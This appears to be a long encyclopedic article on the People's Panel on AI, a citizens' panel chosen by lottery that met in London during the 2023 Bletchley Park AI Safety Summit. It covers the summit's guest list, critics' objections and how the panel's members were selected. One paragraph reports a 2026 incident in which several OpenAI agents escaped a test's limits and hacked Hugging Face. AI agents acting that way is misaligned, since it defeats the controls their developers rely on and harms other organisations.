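# The People's Panel on AI at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

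## What was the People's Panel on AI, and what events did it accompany?

The People's Panel on AI was a small group of members of the public who met in London during the week of the UK government's AI Safety Summit to work out what they wanted governments and companies to do about artificial intelligence. The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for citizens' panels, picked 12 people from across England. From 31 October to 3 November 2023, they attended the AI Fringe, a public programme of talks alongside the summit, questioned experts and discussed what they had heard. On the last afternoon, they presented seven recommendations to an audience from industry, government, academia and civil society (charities, unions and campaign groups). In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, Tim Davies (2023) thanked 11 members by first name that day, one fewer than the lottery had selected.

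The summit had closed the day before. The public had no formal role in it, but people could ask officials questions online beforehand and watch the keynote speeches on a livestream.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, a week after dozens of experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do. Its subject narrowed over the following months. In June, the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* described the topic as "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". In August, its *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* described it as the risks of AI "especially at the frontier". By the time officials published a full introduction to the event, the frontier had become the focus. The wording of press releases is slight evidence, and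 the June one already mentioned the most significant risks, but each document emphasised the frontier more than the last.

The government used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models of the day and their successors. The UK Government, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), identified two kinds of danger from such models. One was misuse, for example by someone who gets a model's help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting in line with human intentions. Officials left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums, such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UK's own work on AI regulation. They said they wanted to avoid duplicating existing work and did not mean to minimise those problems.

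The summit had five objectives:

1. a shared understanding of frontier risks and of the need to act on them;
2. a process for countries to go on working together;
3. safety measures for individual organisations to take;
4. areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do;
5. a demonstration that safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

The government planned for around 100 participants because it thought the discussion had to be small to be useful. About 150 came, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On 1 November they held roundtables, first on the risks of frontier AI and then on what governments, companies and others should do about them. On 2 November political leaders, AI developers and some civil society representatives met to discuss working together.

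The summit's best-known result was the Bletchley Declaration. The UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced on the first day that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to the declaration together with the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI already in use in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and lists fairness, privacy and bias among the matters that need attention. It then discusses frontier models, which the signatories believed had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop their own policies in response, support a research network and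 meet again in 2024, but the declaration contains no binding rules. They also listed nations, international forums, companies, civil society and academia as those who would have to work together on AI safety, and did not include ordinary members of the public.

Two more agreements followed on 2 November. Several countries and the leading developers backed state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, and the countries present supported a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

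How far the government had consulted the public before the summit became a minor point of dispute. In UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology minister Paul Scully claimed that ministers and officials had led "an inclusive public dialogue on international safety". Davies had already written, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023), that the official engagement involved "few (if any) direct discussions with members of the public". The government's own programme mostly supports Davies's account. Its four official preparatory events were with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. As public engagement, it listed a question session on X with Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, another on LinkedIn with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the livestream.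 These were inclusive in the sense that anyone in the world could join in, but typing a question to a minister is very different from an extended discussion in which officials find out what people think and why.

At the Bletchley Park summit, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University highlighted calls to include randomly chosen citizens in AI advisory bodies, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023).

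### The AI Fringe

The Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November, with its main venue at the British Library in London. Milltown Partners, a communications and policy consultancy, organised it. Clifford Chance's *The UK AI Safety Summit and Fringe* (2023) lists the law firm among those that helped, along with Google DeepMind, the AI company Faculty, the Alan Turing Institute and the Partnership on AI. It says the aim was to bring as many views as possible into the conversation about AI safety.

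In *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a report from early 2024, the AI Fringe partners set out three goals: to bring together industry, civil society and academia, to give a platform to communities historically left out of debates about AI, and to improve understanding of AI so that organisations could benefit from it. The Fringe covered a much wider range of subjects than the summit. *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) lists the themes of its five days, which began on the Monday with "AI for everyone", went on to AI safety in practice, culture, climate, work, law and democracy, and ended on the Friday with what should come next. Gina Neff, a Cambridge academic, spoke on the future of work on the Thursday. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) reports a fellow speaker's remark that people and companies were asking themselves whether all of this was up to them.

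The Fringe was separate from the government's event, as both Smith and the organisers stress, but it involved some of the same people and organisations. Although it had a broader agenda and was open to the public, it was not really a counter-summit. Three of its partners, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, had each co-hosted an official pre-summit workshop. Another partner was Google DeepMind, whose chief executive had welcomed the summit in the June announcement. The speakers on the panel's first afternoon at the British Library included Nick Clegg of Meta and the Conservative MP Chloe Smith, who had been technology secretary earlier that year.

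The AI Fringe has continued since the Bletchley Park summit. AIhub's *AI Fringe 2024* (2024) reports that it returned for half a day in June 2024, timed to go with the next summit, in Seoul. In 2026 the AI Fringe, still run by Milltown Partners, held a debrief with techUK after the summit in India.

### Connected by Data and its partners

Connected by Data, a small campaign group, organised the panel. Its *Global Digital Compact Consultation Input Submission* (2023) describes it as a non-profit company founded in March 2022. Jeni Tennison, a specialist in data policy, founded and runs it. According to its *About us*, it wants communities to have "a powerful say in decisions about data". So the organisers had a position before the week began, and they were public about it. Computer Weekly names the group among the notable signatories of an open letter that called the summit a missed opportunity.

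Davies, the group's research and practice director, had the idea in about September 2023, after listening to a podcast episode on citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review. In the Oregon scheme, a randomly selected group of voters studies an upcoming ballot measure and writes a short statement about it for other voters. In a post on Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes* page, Davies describes drafting a rough concept note for a similar review of the summit and the Fringe. The reasoning was that if AI is going to affect everyone, industry, government and elite institutions should not be the only ones shaping the debate. The analogy with Oregon is loose in one respect, because nobody was going to vote on the Bletchley Declaration. The panel's audience was the people already in the debate, who could choose whether to act on what it said.

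The organisers also hoped that the panel might anchor the week's discussions in public concerns (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*). They wanted to show that public participation could be organised quickly, since a common complaint is that technology moves too fast for it. The project went from design to delivery in six weeks.

Several organisations made that possible. Hopkins Van Mil's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) announced the project and the firm's own part in it, which was to run the discussions. Hopkins Van Mil specialises in this kind of facilitation. The Sortition Foundation handled the selection. As Connected by Data (2024) set out in a later account, the money came from three places:

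- the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which was the anchor funder;
- the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, a University of Cambridge programme on the use of AI in research;
- the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, which also ran a "Hopes and Fears Lab" where panel members talked one to one with scientists.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, paid for an independent evaluation.

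These roles overlapped a good deal. Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute were partners of the Fringe, and a director of Milltown Partners, which ran the Fringe, sat on the panel's advisory group with people from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Kavli Centre. The panel was therefore reviewing an event run by a company that helped advise it, which is relevant when reading its comments on the Fringe. The arrangement has an innocent explanation, because the panel needed seats at the Fringe and a slot in its programme. Connected by Data credits Milltown's openness with making the experiment work.

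A different project, the Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI, has almost the same name. Manchester Metropolitan University started it in 2022, and it trained nine local residents to question businesses and researchers about their AI products.

### Sortition, deliberation and mini-publics

Sortition means choosing people by lottery. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen this way, who deliberate on an issue and report what they think. In deliberation, members hear evidence, question experts, give each other reasons and perhaps change their minds. The format was well established by 2023. Connected by Data cites an OECD count of around 700 recent citizens' assemblies, which are larger versions of a panel like this one.

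Jury service is the familiar comparison, since courts also present evidence to people with no special training and trust them to reach a sensible view together. Panel members drew the parallel themselves. *Let's give people power over AI*, by Tennison and Davies, quotes their remark that citizens on juries are already "trusted to make life-impacting and significant decisions". But jurors have to serve, whereas panel members had volunteered for the draw. A jury decides the narrow question of guilt after hearing two opposing sides in a trial supervised by a judge, while the panel had the whole of AI policy to consider and heard speakers chosen by the organisers or the Fringe. The organisers used the word "verdict" for the closing session, but the panel could only make recommendations, whereas a jury's verdict takes effect.

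Deliberation also differs from an opinion poll, which records what a large number of people think when asked. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI*, argued that the approach would "dig deeper than polling" and bring out people's considered opinions. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute later argued more cautiously that large surveys have a place, and that deliberation is most useful where a policy involves trade-offs that people need time to grapple with. That seems right, and AI policy involves many such trade-offs. But a dozen people cannot provide a reliable estimate of how many of their fellow citizens agree with them.

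Connected by Data called the exercise a "deliberative review". Its *Involving the public in AI policymaking* defines this as a mini-public that observes, questions and publicly reviews debates and decisions about AI. Organisers of a citizens' assembly normally build a programme of evidence from scratch, but much of this panel's programme already existed in the Fringe. That was a large part of why the panel could be set up in six weeks. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitation, had worried that such speed would not do deliberation justice. She afterwards thought it had, though she was judging her own firm's work.

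Under this arrangement, the panel saw the summit only from outside. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023) records that members were at the Fringe on 1 November when the Declaration came out. The next day they watched recordings of the closing plenary, in which the summit's working groups had reported their conclusions.

### Timeline

All dates are in 2023.

- 7 June: Sunak announces that the UK will host a summit on AI safety.
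- 24 August: The government names Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, as the venue and fixes the dates.
- 4 September: The government publishes the five objectives.
- About September: Davies circulates the concept note for a citizens' review.
- 11 October: Hopkins Van Mil announces the panel. The first of the four official pre-summit workshops takes place on the same day.
- 25 October: The 12 panel members meet for the first time, for two hours on Zoom. The government publishes a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.
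- 27 October: Seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish their safety policies.
- 30 October: The AI Fringe opens, and the open letter to Sunak appears.
- 31 October: Panel members travel to London and attend their first Fringe session.
- 1 November: The summit opens, and the participating countries agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- 2 November: The summit closes. Panel members question a group of experts that includes an official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which organised the summit.
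- 3 November: The panel settles its recommendations in the morning and presents them at 13:30 at Friends House, near Euston station.

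## Who was invited to Bletchley Park, and why did campaigners object?

The official guest list for Bletchley Park names 120 governments and organisations, but no trade unions or local community groups, and it has no places for members of the public. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals objected in an open letter to Sunak. They were right that workers had been left out, but less right about civil society as a whole, because the government had invited several of the AI industry's best-known critics, including two who signed the letter.

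### The guest list

The UK Government sorted its confirmed attendees into four groups. The published version carries the date 31 October, the day before the summit.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Royal Society, Stanford University, Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent, techUK |
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | United States, China, India, Kenya |
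| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, European Commission |

These are organisations rather than people, and some must have sent more than one of the 150 or so who came.

Of the 46 entries in the academic and civil society group, 17 are universities or centres within them, and Oxford appears three times. Others are national academies, research institutes and public bodies, including the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency whose chair, Matt Clifford, was Sunak's summit representative. Cohere for AI is the research arm of a company that has its own entry under industry. That leaves about 18 think tanks, funders, research non-profits and campaign groups. Several of these, such as the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, work mainly on extreme risks.

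Half of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, an article by the technology news site UKTN. UKTN counted 34 technology companies among the 40. Eighteen were large established firms, and 16 were start-ups or growing companies, mostly older and bigger ones.

Only six of the EU's 27 member states appear: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The government seems to have chosen them early, since the press had already named the same six in the first week of September, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

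### Secrecy before the summit

The public knew little of this for most of October. Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* reports that The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, repeatedly asked DSIT for the guest list about two weeks before the summit. The department replied that it was "entirely normal" for a summit of this kind not to confirm attendees so far ahead. Labour politicians also complained that the government had not told them about its plans, according to PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*.

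The department's answer is reasonable for presidents and prime ministers, whose plans change and whose movements need protecting, but less clearly so for universities or charities. The delay also hurt the government. Journalists focused on the famous names, so the guests who became known early were mostly technology companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Palantir. Anyone following the news in October would have concluded that almost all the guests came from industry. A list published in the middle of the month would have corrected that impression and given the groups left off it time to ask for an invitation.

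### The open letter

Three organisations coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, which was about to bring the panel to London; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The TUC published the full text.

The signatories began with the government's own statement that AI would fundamentally alter the way people live and work. If that was true, they argued, the people whose lives and work were going to change ought to be there, and the summit had "marginalised" them. Their other objections were distinct, although press coverage tended to run them together:

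- The government had been selective in involving civil society and had given it a limited part.
- The summit was taking place behind closed doors.
- The companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for them.
- The agenda dwelt on remote "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, when AI was already hurting people.

The campaigners' examples of present harms included being fired by an algorithm and being unfairly profiled for a loan because of one's identity or postcode. They also cited biometric surveillance, discredited methods of predictive policing, and small businesses and artists losing out as a few technology companies gained power. They asked for the communities most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in whatever followed it.

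Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and the Open Data Institute among the signatories, along with British unions such as Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists. International union federations also signed, the largest of which represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories. That figure indicates how much of organised labour objected, but nobody had polled the members, and the federations overlap. Some people who had advised the government signed too, including Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning.

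People who supported the letter differed over how much weight future risks deserved. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group dismissed them as "apocalyptic". The TUC's Mary Towers, quoted in Newsio's *Elon Musk and ChatGPT boss jet in for UK's AI summit* (2023), said that the government should address future risks as long as this did not come at the expense of tackling existing harms. The letter describes talk of existential risk as speculation, but it also argues that dealing with today's problems would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

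### The case for a small summit

About a month before the summit, Clifford had explained on X that the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting and had a small venue, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*. The 100 or so seats would go in roughly equal parts to ministers, heads of companies building frontier AI, academics and international civil society. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, admitted to UKTN that the lack of space was a "downside", but thought it had forced the organisers to be disciplined about the guest list and agenda.

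Sunak explained the focus on extreme risks in a speech on 26 October. He did not think people needed to lose sleep over these risks yet, but he argued that the consequences would be so serious that governments should try to understand them first.

Clifford made the argument at greater length to MPs on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4, then the best-known large model, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected models released in 2024 to have cost 10 to 100 times as much. More spending reliably produced more capable models, he argued, but not even the developers could predict what a particular model would be able to do, and almost anyone would be able to use it. Companies could not test adequately for the worst outcomes on their own, because they lacked governments' secret knowledge of biological and cyber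 threats and competition would push them to release early. Governments therefore needed an agreement with a handful of companies before the next models came out.

Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who appeared with Clifford, added that regulators already covered present harms. The Information Commissioner dealt with data protection, for example, and other bodies with medicines and competition. Mian thought the gap was in frontier safety. For this reason, officials believed they could give the summit a narrow subject without abandoning other AI harms, though several MPs on the committee doubted that the existing regulators had all the powers they needed.

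On this account, the companies had been invited to face scrutiny. Clifford denied that the approach amounted to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Very large companies would have to open their models to testing, while small firms would be left alone. Tech Monitor quotes him making a version of this argument earlier, when he said the aim was the opposite of letting big technology companies "pull up the drawbridge".

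This is a good argument for the second day. Nine developers were on a separate invitation list for that day, and all nine joined the agreement on testing before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Clifford conceded that any of them could withdraw, but a meeting of several hundred people would probably not have produced it.

That argument is much weaker for the first day, which consisted of roundtable discussions. Clifford had said that only companies building the most powerful models would come, but the published list also includes Sony, Salesforce, the data company Palantir, the cybersecurity firms Darktrace and Trail of Bits, and Helsing, a German defence start-up. There may have been good reasons for inviting each of them, but the organisers had evidently relaxed their own rule and could have invited the TUC too.

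### What officials said to the critics

The closest the government came to answering the letter was also at the hearing on 8 November, when the Labour MP Dawn Butler told Mian that some organisations had felt left out. Mian thought the press had slightly overdone the story. Journalists had described a divide between civil society groups worried about present harms and companies worried about existential ones. Mian called this "massively oversold", because the civil society organisations on the published list did not all care about one category of risk, and companies also worked on bias and transparency.

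Later in the hearing another MP asked why the government was disbanding some of its advisory bodies. Lawrence had been interim chair of one of these, the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, until the government closed it that September. Mian replied that the department still wanted a wide range of expertise, and that this had guided its choice of countries, civil society organisations, academics and companies for the summit.

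Clifford disputed the charge that the summit had ignored bias. Each roundtable had opened with a presentation from the government's new AI Safety Institute, and one was about bias and social harms. Researchers had shown that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's messages hinted that the user was working class.

That striking demonstration counts against the idea that officials cared only about catastrophe, but no trade union was in the room when they showed it. At the hearing, neither Mian nor Clifford explained why the unions were absent. Mian defended the variety of civil society organisations present, which was the easier part of the complaint to answer.

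### How well the objections hold up

The civil society groups on the guest list included the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that is among the most persistent critics of the large technology companies, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which is best known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial recognition. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology were also on the guest list. AI Now and Mozilla were among the letter's signatories (Cantwell-Corn, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). Mozilla's position was particularly odd because it had signed the protest while its foundation was both invited to the summit and paying for much of the People's Panel.

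The human rights group ARTICLE 19, another signatory, suggested that the government had picked its guests carefully because of its own record on surveillance. That is hard to believe, because the government invited the Algorithmic Justice League, a group likely to ask awkward questions about facial recognition.

Small technology companies also complained of being shut out. In The Next Web (2023), Ekaterina Almasque of the investment firm OpenOcean called their exclusion disappointing. This complaint is overstated, since start-ups had some places, though fewer than they wanted. The guests included no unions, but they did include Mistral, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all known for releasing models or tools openly.

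The objection about corporate dominance is harder to judge. Companies and their associations made up a third of the list, a large share but not a majority. The second day is better evidence for the critics. Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, attended alongside government leaders and company executives, so Byline Times had been wrong to expect civil society to be entirely absent. But Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told them she was "one of woefully few civil society voices" present. She argued that the race to build ever larger models would entrench the few companies that controlled the chips, cloud services and data, and she wanted people without a financial interest in the outcome to lead the discussion.

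Attendance figures also don't show who shaped the agenda. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* points out that "frontier AI", the term favoured at the summit, echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. This may hint at industry influence, but governments often borrow an industry's vocabulary without adopting its interests. Felipe Thomaz, an Oxford marketing academic quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, went further and attributed the outcome to a year of lobbying by the largest AI companies to make it harder for newcomers to compete. Clifford and Thomaz were interpreting much the same fact, that the new checks applied to the biggest developers. Whether such checks hold those companies back or protect them depends on how strict the checks are and who else must later pass them, which nobody could have known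 in November 2023.

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic, one of the companies at Bletchley Park, while remaining chair of ARIA. The campaigners had worried about this kind of closeness between government and industry, although a job accepted in 2026 is not evidence of what Clifford intended in 2023.

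The letter was right about the agenda's emphasis, but the agenda did include some present harms. One of the first day's roundtables dealt with the risks of integrating frontier models into society. Reporting back from it, Marietje Schaake of Stanford called for better evaluations that take account of how people actually use AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute noticed that over the preceding months, after hearing from critics, the government had widened the range of harms from frontier systems it was willing to discuss to include misinformation. An automated system that sacks a warehouse worker still fell outside that range, because it need not involve a frontier model.

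The signatories' description of extreme risks as speculation now looks mistaken. Onwurah's 2026 letter also asked ministers about an incident that July, in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another Bletchley guest. This was not the catastrophe Sunak had described, but AI systems did get out of their developer's control. The incident doesn't weaken the signatories' other point, that people were already losing jobs and loans because of much simpler systems and had nobody at the summit to speak for them.

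### Late invitations and the Global South

The governments at Bletchley Park came from a wider range of regions than the other guests, and included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Turkey. But Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, judged representation of the Global South outside governments to be "middling at best", with European and American research institutions taking up much of the list. Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies listed, only six are based outside Europe and North America: two in China and one each in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Argentina and The Gambia.

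Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, blamed the process for part of this. Organisations outside government learned they were going a month or less beforehand. A British visa took three weeks on average, and many groups in poorer countries would also have had to find money for the journey. Even a well-meaning host would therefore end up with guests who lived nearby or had large travel budgets.

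### What the guests said afterwards

Some of the sharpest criticism came from twelve civil society participants in the summit, whose joint statement appears in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*. They warned that the government had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI, and that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing and give people a means of redress. They agreed with Sunak that companies should not mark their own homework, but they wanted legislation rather than the voluntary promises the summit had produced.

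The twelve signatories included both the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, and the Algorithmic Justice League. This supports Mian's claim that the division between the two camps was exaggerated. It also makes the complaint about the guest list harder to dismiss as one faction's grievance.

Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who also signed, told Scientific American that the main discussions had left out the harm AI does to data labellers, who sort and tag the material that models learn from. This omission perhaps best illustrates why the absence of workers mattered. Frontier models depend on this labour, so the subject would have fitted even the government's narrow agenda, and a union or a labellers' association would probably have raised it.

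Other guests were more satisfied. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank on the guest list, thought that the relationships formed at the summit might matter as much as its formal commitments, since many of the ministers, diplomats, company heads and researchers were meeting for the first time. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the event in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. His answer to whether all the right people had been there was "of course not", because the debate was far bigger than a hundred or so guests. But he said that there had been a wide range of expert views, that China had come, and that the realistic alternative was no summit.

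Martin's last point is a fair defence of holding the event, but it does not explain the choice of guests, because adding two or three unions would not have put the summit at risk. Julian David, the head of techUK, argued for inviting China by saying he had wondered whether it would be better to bring together only "people like us" and had decided it would not. His argument applies just as well to unions. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told Computer Weekly that she would like trade unions and a wider range of communities to be more involved in future summits.

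## How were the panel's members chosen, and what did they do?

The Sortition Foundation drew the panel's 12 members from more than 490 volunteers, balancing them by sex, age, ethnicity, location and familiarity with AI. In London, the members tried ChatGPT, talked to scientists and attended the AI Fringe.

### From a mailing list to 12 places

Davies reports that the Foundation first sent information about the panel to an opt-in list of possible participants. More than 490 of them expressed an interest. The Foundation then chose 12 of these volunteers by stratified lottery, a random draw that must produce a group with set proportions of certain traits.

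Citizens' assemblies usually hold two lotteries, one to decide who gets an invitation and another among the people who reply. For an assembly of 50 people, Sortition Foundation's *Sortition Services* (2025) describes picking 15,000 households at random from a national address database, such as Royal Mail's, and posting an invitation to each. A typical mailing is 5,000 to 10,000 letters, according to *Sortition*, a guide from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation. The People's Panel had only the lottery among people who replied, so anyone who had never joined the list had no chance of a place.

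Using the list probably made the timetable possible. The members first met only two weeks after Hopkins Van Mil announced the panel on 11 October, which would have left very little time to print and post thousands of letters and wait for answers.

Sending letters at random does not produce a balanced set of volunteers either. Sortition Foundation's *Why Sortition Algorithms?* gives the example of a city where 10,000 letters bring in about 400 replies. Older people may have more time to answer, and people in poorer districts may doubt that anyone would listen to them. A plain random draw from those 400 would give the assembly the same bias. So the organisers set targets, based on census figures and the assembly's purpose, and allow only selections that meet them.

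### How a stratified lottery works

Suppose ten people volunteer for a panel of four. The organisers want two women and two men, and they want two of the four to be under 45. Older women are the keenest to take part, and only one man under 45 volunteers.

There are 210 ways to pick four people from ten, and only 27 of them meet both targets. If the organisers simply drew four names from a hat, they would get a balanced panel about one time in eight. In a stratified lottery they rule out the other 183 combinations and pick one of the 27 at random. Everyone still has a chance, but the chances are far from equal:

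| Group | Volunteers | Chance of a place for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Older women | 4 | 22% |
| Older men | 3 | 37% |
| Younger women | 2 | 56% |
| Younger men | 1 | 89% |

The younger man is almost sure of a place because 24 of the 27 balanced panels include him. No balanced panel can include more than one older woman, because two older women would have to sit with two younger men, and only one younger man volunteered. The four older women are therefore competing for at most one seat, so they cannot all have better than a 1 in 4 chance. An equal lottery would give everyone a 4 in 10 chance.

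Other panels face this problem too. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) explains that correcting a lopsided pool makes exactly equal chances of selection mathematically impossible, so the usual aim is to make them as equal as the targets allow. Researchers have written algorithms to do this and are still improving them. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes a method that can keep everyone's chances at the level the organisers prescribe while making the draw as random as possible in every other respect.

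Organisers can also loosen some of the targets, which leaves more possible panels to choose from. In the Sortition Foundation's example of an eight-person panel, there must be exactly four women and four men, but the number of people from the north of the city can be anywhere from three to five.

### Who the members were

The lottery for the People's Panel took account of at least seven traits. Tennison and Davies list age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, region, whether people lived in a rural or urban area, and how deprived that area was. Each of the 12 members made up about 8% of the panel and counted towards all seven targets at once, so the panel could only roughly match the population.

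The draw produced an even split between women and men, ages from 22 to 70, and an ethnic mix broadly like the UK's. Tennison and Davies mention retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners among the members. Some members felt confident explaining what AI is and how it works, and others had never really thought about it. Balancing familiarity with AI was sensible, because people who volunteer to spend four days discussing it are probably more interested in it than most.

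Accounts differ on where the members came from. The Kavli Centre (KCESP) says they were selected from across the UK, and one member also wrote of "all corners of the UK". But Davies consistently says they came from England, as does techUK (2023) in the programme for a conference where the panel appeared that December. Davies's account is more reliable, since Connected by Data commissioned the lottery and published a map of members' journeys. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland therefore had no members on a panel discussing UK policy.

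All 12 members joined the Zoom call on 25 October. The one missing from Davies's closing thanks probably dropped out before the London sessions, because Margaret (2024), in *Speech at AI UK Conference by member of People's Panel on AI*, recalls travelling down to meet ten strangers. The Sortition Foundation normally phones the people it has selected and replaces anyone who can no longer come, but there were only six days between the call and the first day in London, which left little time to find and brief a substitute. Losing one person would also have slightly upset the even split of six women and six men.

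Involve recommends protecting members' identities, as courts do for jurors, so that nobody can lobby or pressure them. Connected by Data followed this advice only in part. Its bulletins quoted members anonymously during the week but gave their first names on the last day, and the AI Fringe report later printed the surnames of seven. Strict anonymity would have been hard to maintain with a public presentation, and the risk of lobbying was small once the recommendations were out.

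### Preparation and facilitation

The organisers had six weeks to find money, members, rooms and speakers. *What I've been doing* (2023), a note by a Connected by Data staff member from 2 November, describes the final weeks as "a whirlwind" of logistics. Days before the London sessions, when the members had already met on Zoom, Davies was still inviting readers of the first bulletin to volunteer as expert witnesses.

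At an event that Connected by Data held in 2024, Henrietta Hopkins said the pace was very unlike that of her firm's other projects. She no longer had her early doubts, insisted that she had stuck to the principles of deliberation, and was trying to bring what she called "lightning deliberation" into other work. She thought the speed had created momentum and the intensity of the week had helped members to trust each other without all having to agree. This is plausible, but a short timetable also leaves people less time to check what a speaker has told them or to hear from someone who disagrees.

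The panel's facilitators had to run the discussion without taking sides. They planned the sessions between Fringe events, split members into small groups, set them exercises, drew out the quieter ones and kept a record. Hopkins Van Mil wanted members to take part in the Fringe "meaningfully and with confidence". Margaret remembers the facilitators persuading the group that nobody would think any comment silly. Members were soon talking so heatedly that Hopkins and her colleague Jamie struggled to write everything down.

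The record mattered because the facilitators had to turn four days of talk into a document. According to Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, they typed up flip-charts and transcribed recordings afterwards, and had published their findings by 17 November. Facilitators have some influence over the result even when they offer no opinions, because they choose the exercises and decide how to condense what people said. The daily bulletins instead contain what Connected by Data's staff picked out while observing, and Davies acknowledged selecting the material. An independent evaluator also watched the sessions and helped the team adjust during the week.

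### The first meeting

The two-hour Zoom call was mainly an introduction, and members compared their experience of AI. Some had used it at work, planned a holiday with ChatGPT, filled in parts of a photograph or talked to a smart assistant, while others had never used an AI tool.

The organisers asked members which issues were already on their minds. Members raised healthcare, where most of their hopeful examples came from, as well as social media, jobs, manipulated information, dependence on AI and the danger of AI getting into the wrong hands. Some preferred to learn more before naming any issues. When the organisers asked members for one word for how they felt about AI that evening, the answers included "frightened", "trepidation", "curious" and "potential".

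In the following week, members had to summarise what they learned, compare it with their hopes and expectations, imagine how the public might take part in decisions about AI, and make recommendations.

### Tuesday 31 October

Members travelled to London in the morning and began with AI they already knew, such as social media feeds, smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. Tennison and Davies chose this starting point because they thought that describing a technology as brand new and complex discourages people from judging it, whereas anyone who owns a smart speaker can say what is good or bad about it. Davies noticed that these examples also helped members think about frontier AI. Someone who has considered who should control a smart speaker's recordings has some idea of what to ask about a more powerful system.

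In the afternoon they went to the British Library for their first Fringe session. They heard from Nick Clegg of Meta and Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*. Chloe Smith, the former technology secretary, and the computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt then discussed why AI safety needed attention now. Neff, who was also in the audience, recorded Shadbolt's view that frontier models "are not conscious and won't become so". Shadbolt also wanted schools to teach children a new kind of digital civics, because AI could affect so many public services.

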